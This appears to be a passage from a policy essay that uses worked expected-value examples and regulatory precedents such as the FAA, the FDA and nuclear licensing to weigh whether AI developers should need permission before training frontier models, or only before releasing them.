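Suppose that training a model costs 1 billion dollars and releasing it brings 3 billion in benefits. One model in five is dangerous and would also do 20 billion of damage if released. Nobody can tell which ones before training. After training, the regulator approves every safe model and wrongly approves a dangerous one with probability *p*.

| Model | Regulator's decision | Probability | Net result (billions) |
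|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Approve | 0.8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Dangerous | Refuse | 0.2 × (1 − *p*) | −1 |
| Dangerous | Approve | 0.2 × *p* | 3 − 20 − 1 = −18 |

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding the products gives a training run an expected value of 1.4 − 3.4*p* billion. That is 1.4 billion if the regulator never makes a mistake and −2 billion if the regulator approves everything. Not training is worth zero, so it becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 1.4 ÷ 3.4, or about 41%.

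The forward-looking comparison gives officials no reason to approve a model they know to be dangerous, because 20 billion of damage outweighs 3 billion of benefits whatever the developer has spent. They will approve one only if their tests miss the danger or if they are swayed by something else, such as the sunk-cost effect, fear of blame or the company's lobbying. If the tests miss 10% of dangerous models, *p* would pass 41% only if these pressures led officials to approve more than a third of the models they had correctly identified as dangerous, which would make them a very weak regulator. Neither the reactor cases nor the psychology experiments give a reliable figure for how often officials would give in.

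But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a dangerous model would do 200 billion of damage, not training becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 3.6%, and ordinary testing mistakes could push it that high. If only one model in twenty is dangerous and the damage is again 20 billion, training has an expected gain of 1 billion even under a regulator who approves everything. If officials mistakenly refuse a quarter of safe models, the 41% threshold falls to about 24%.

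A perfectly rational regulator who decides after training can leave society worse off, as with the finished power plant in the first example, but only in a narrow range of cases. In this example, those cases are models certain to do between 2 and 3 billion of damage, which are not worth training but are worth releasing once trained. Requiring permission before training would prevent this loss, as long as officials could estimate the damage in advance. The range would be narrower if much of the training were reusable.

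### Evidence before and during the run

The 41% figure is based on the assumption that officials know nothing about an individual model before training, so they can only authorise every run or none. Even a rough early warning would let them do better. Suppose developers propose 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and a review before training flags 15 of the dangerous ones and 20 of the safe ones. If officials refuse those 35 projects, only 5 of the remaining 65 are dangerous.

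Officials could also let every run start and test the models when half the money has been spent. Their tests should be more accurate by then because they would have a partly trained model to examine. Suppose they catch 19 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly stop 4 of the 80 safe ones, and each stopped run loses half a billion dollars. The table shows the total value of all 100 proposals in billions of dollars, depending on how often officials would approve a finished model that was dangerous.

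| Dangerous models approved after training | Authorise every run | Refuse flagged projects before training | Test halfway and stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 115 | 139.5 |
| 10% | 106 | 106.5 | 137.8 |
| 50% | −30 | 72.5 | 131 |
| 100% | −200 | 30 | 122.5 |

If officials never approve a dangerous model after training, the early review does more harm than good, because it turns away 20 safe models. At a 10% error rate it makes almost no difference, and at higher rates it is very valuable. The halfway test does better than the early review in every row, and far better than authorising every run unless late review is almost perfect. It stops most dangerous models before the final decision.

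These figures assume that officials stop a run when it fails the test. By then the developer has spent half a billion, so there is some sunk-cost pressure, but less than at the end of the run. The figures also assume that the danger shows halfway through, but some dangerous abilities may appear only later. OpenAI's experience in 2026 at least suggests that stopping is practical, since it held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for some time and then restarted one.

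Late review is less useful if a model can do harm before anyone asks to release it. If each dangerous model does an extra 2 billion of expected damage before the release decision, the value of a run with late review alone falls to 1 − 3.4*p* billion, so not training is better once *p* exceeds 29%. If the extra damage is 7 billion, the average run is worth nothing even with a perfect late review, because the damage has been done by the time officials refuse.

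### What permission to train would involve

*Frontier AI Regulation* considered licences for development. It also proposed that developers assess risks before training and avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next, though it said such practices were still at an early stage. Smaller jumps would make it easier for officials to decide before training, because they could learn more about a planned model from the previous one.

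*Certified Safe* sets out a full procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It would apply to any model a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No model had used that many when the report came out in 2024. Grok 4 probably has since then, because the chips in Epoch's estimate would have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ operations even at a quarter of their top speed.

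The developer would have to apply for a training authorisation. Its application would describe the model's design and data, the training timetable, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres. It would also predict the test scores of several checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training. A board of officials and independent experts would examine the predictions before the run could start.

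Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because a company that overestimated its model would have to pay for safety and security measures it did not need, while one that underestimated it would risk a pause. If the scores at a checkpoint fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps add protection. The board could halt the run in extreme cases, for example if a model a third of the way through training already matched the best in the world and seemed likely to improve much further.

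The board could also pause a run if it probably wouldn't have authorised the run under the revised predictions. This would help counter the sunk-cost effect, because officials would have to judge the model as if nobody had spent anything on it. The test is stricter than a forward-looking comparison, which would count only the cost of finishing the run. But the strictness may be worthwhile, because it removes a developer's incentive to start with a modest prediction and rely on the money already spent to protect the project later. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had a similar aim when they proposed reviews during construction.

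A training authorisation would not allow the developer to release the model. During training, officials and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and the tests for checking whether the model meets them. Under an American combined licence, by contrast, officials fix the acceptance criteria before construction. Officials could adapt the list in *Certified Safe* to what they learn from the checkpoints, but they would negotiate it while the sunk cost was growing. They could reduce this problem by fixing the most important requirements before authorising the run and then only adding to them.

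The aircraft procedure that *Certified Safe* draws on relies more on late review than the proposal does. Manufacturers build expensive prototypes with less supervision than the proposal recommends for training, and the FAA then decides whether to certify the design. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's safety record, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That is some evidence that late review can work, but the count leaves out the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Manufacturers can also usually change a faulty aircraft and test it again, so the record is little evidence of how often the FAA would refuse one outright.

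Drug regulation is a closer precedent for deciding in stages. According to *Certified Safe*, the US Food and Drug Administration must approve each phase of a drug's human trials before that phase begins, so a company asks permission several times as its spending grows. The agency has also held back finished products. In the early 1960s, its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug caused birth defects, mostly in other countries.

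Under the main American bills of late 2026, regulators would mostly decide after training. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring permission to train, because officials could demand limits on what goes into developing a model. But it would not require permission for every large run, so a run would go ahead if officials did nothing.

### Theft and internal use are separate reasons

*Certified Safe* gives a different reason for deciding before training, which is to prevent anyone from stealing the model or using it irresponsibly. These dangers would exist even if training were free. A developer would remove them if it could lock its model away perfectly until the release decision, but officials could still be reluctant to waste a billion-dollar model.

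The two kinds of argument also lead to different rules. The best protection against theft is a secure data centre. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying each data centre according to the attackers it could withstand, so that one able to stop only moderate attacks could not be used to train a model that foreign governments would try to steal. A law could require this certification without making developers ask permission for each training run. Likewise, a law could require a review before a company's own staff use a model, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

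Neither rule would relieve officials of sunk-cost pressure, because the developer would still finish training before the main decision. A review before internal use would also come too late if the model did damage during training or early testing. To guard against that, officials need safeguards in place before training starts and the power to stop the run.

*Certified Safe* accepts that a government might begin by requiring approval before release and add approval before training later, when models become more attractive to thieves. The sunk-cost argument would support requiring approval before training once the unrecoverable cost of a run was large compared with the value of releasing the model, or once officials had shown that they could not refuse approval. A rise in training costs alone might not be enough, because the benefits of a model could rise just as quickly.

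### Predicting what a model will do

Critics can fairly object that officials cannot judge a model before it exists. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. Developers use statistical relationships called scaling laws to forecast a model's general performance from the computing power and data used in training. But a good forecast of a model's average error does not show whether it will be able to help design a weapon. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that methods for predicting particular abilities from such forecasts may miss those that appear suddenly.

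This is a strong objection to a single decision before training. As the table of 100 proposals shows, refusing the flagged projects can reduce the total benefit if the warnings are poor and the later review is good. The objection is weaker against a conditional permit, which officials could issue without knowing exactly what the model could do. They would still need to know whether the developer's security was adequate, what results would trigger a pause, and whether the developer could detect those results in time.

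Uncertainty can also be a reason for more caution. If nobody can say whether a model will be dangerous, and a dangerous one would do enormous damage, even a small chance of wrongly approving it may be too high, as the 200-billion example shows. But a government that refused every run it couldn't predict would also lose the safe models those runs would have produced, and it would never gain the experience needed to improve its predictions.

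### Improvements after the main run

A permit for one big training run would not cover later improvements. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI shifted its effort towards post-training. It expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without further training. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting. Getting models to work through a problem in steps immediately improved the results of all sufficiently capable models.

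Counting post-training towards the computing limit, as *Certified Safe* does, would solve part of this problem. Officials could also require a new permit when a developer planned a substantial amount of further training, but it would be difficult to decide what counts as substantial. Too low a threshold would require developers to get permission for routine updates, while too high a threshold would let them avoid needing a new permit by dividing one large project into several small ones.

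This shift weakens the sunk-cost argument in one respect. If a developer improves a model through several cheaper rounds of training, officials can refuse one round without wasting the others. But the model would already be working, probably with paying customers, and each improvement might look too small to refuse. Someone would then have to compare the latest version with both the previous one and the one officials originally reviewed.

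A regulator deciding whether to permit training can't assess prompting methods that nobody has invented yet, so it also needs the power to reconsider a model already in use. Permission to train can therefore only supplement later reviews.

### Whether a training permit would promise a release

Reviewing a training run before it starts could increase the pressure to approve the finished model. A developer allowed to train may expect to be allowed to deploy, and feel wronged if refused. Senator Humphrey foresaw such a grievance in 1954, and at Kalkar each partial permit made it harder for officials to refuse the reactor. An official who authorised a run would also have that decision to defend.

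In the example, if there is no early review and the regulator later approves 20% of dangerous models, each proposal is worth 0.72 billion on average. Adding the review that flags 35 of the 100 projects before training would raise the average to 0.98 billion if the regulator's later behaviour did not change. But if the training permits made officials so lenient that they approved 60% of the remaining dangerous models, the average would fall to 0.64 billion. Society would then be slightly worse off than with no early review, even though the review had removed three-quarters of the dangerous models.

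A well-designed permit should be able to avoid that large increase in leniency. It could state that it covers only training and list the results that would prevent a release. A different team could then decide on deployment, though the experiments on replacing decision makers give only mixed support for this. Companies that knew the conditions in advance would have less reason to complain about a refusal.

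Some expectation of release is still useful, because a developer is more likely to invest a billion dollars in a safe model if it knows what the model must do to win approval. In *Certified Safe*, when officials agree to the final list of requirements, they imply that a model meeting all of them will be ready for release. That implied promise is safe only if the list covers the important dangers, and nobody yet has a complete list for AI. So officials should promise to apply the listed tests fairly but keep the right to act on a serious danger that the tests don't cover.

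### Large and small developers

Licensing could also protect big companies from competition. *Certified Safe* warns that its procedure might be too burdensome for small or new developers. Its board would decide how closely to supervise a project based partly on the developer's experience, which could make the process easier for established companies. These companies would also have more staff to prepare applications and more influence over the requirements.

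A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company. Suppose that an application cost 5 million dollars. That would be 1% of the roughly 500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. MiniMax spent 141 million on research computing over about a year, of which some 32 million went on final runs, so the same application would add about 16% to that sum. (The 5 million is an invented figure.)

The computing limit is meant to exempt small developers. As long as dangerous models need enormous runs, only rich companies will have to apply, and the cost of computing will keep out more competitors than the paperwork does. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing. *Certified Safe* notes that Mistral-7B, a small model from late 2023, outperformed Gopher, the best model of 2021, although Gopher was forty times its size. Some dangerous models will eventually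 fall below the current limit, and if officials lower it to catch them, more small companies will need permits.

Governments could reduce the burden by subsidising small applicants, publishing standard tests, or exempting models that closely resemble ones already approved. None of these would stop a large company from lobbying for requirements that suit its own methods. Publishing the requirements and letting developers appeal against refusals would at least make such favouritism easier to see.

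A late refusal can hurt a small company more than an early one. OpenAI had an older model to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a new developer might have spent all its investors' money on one model. The company could fail if officials rejected that model after training, so it would have a strong reason to plead for leniency. A refusal before training would leave the company with most of the money for the run, and it could then propose something safer.
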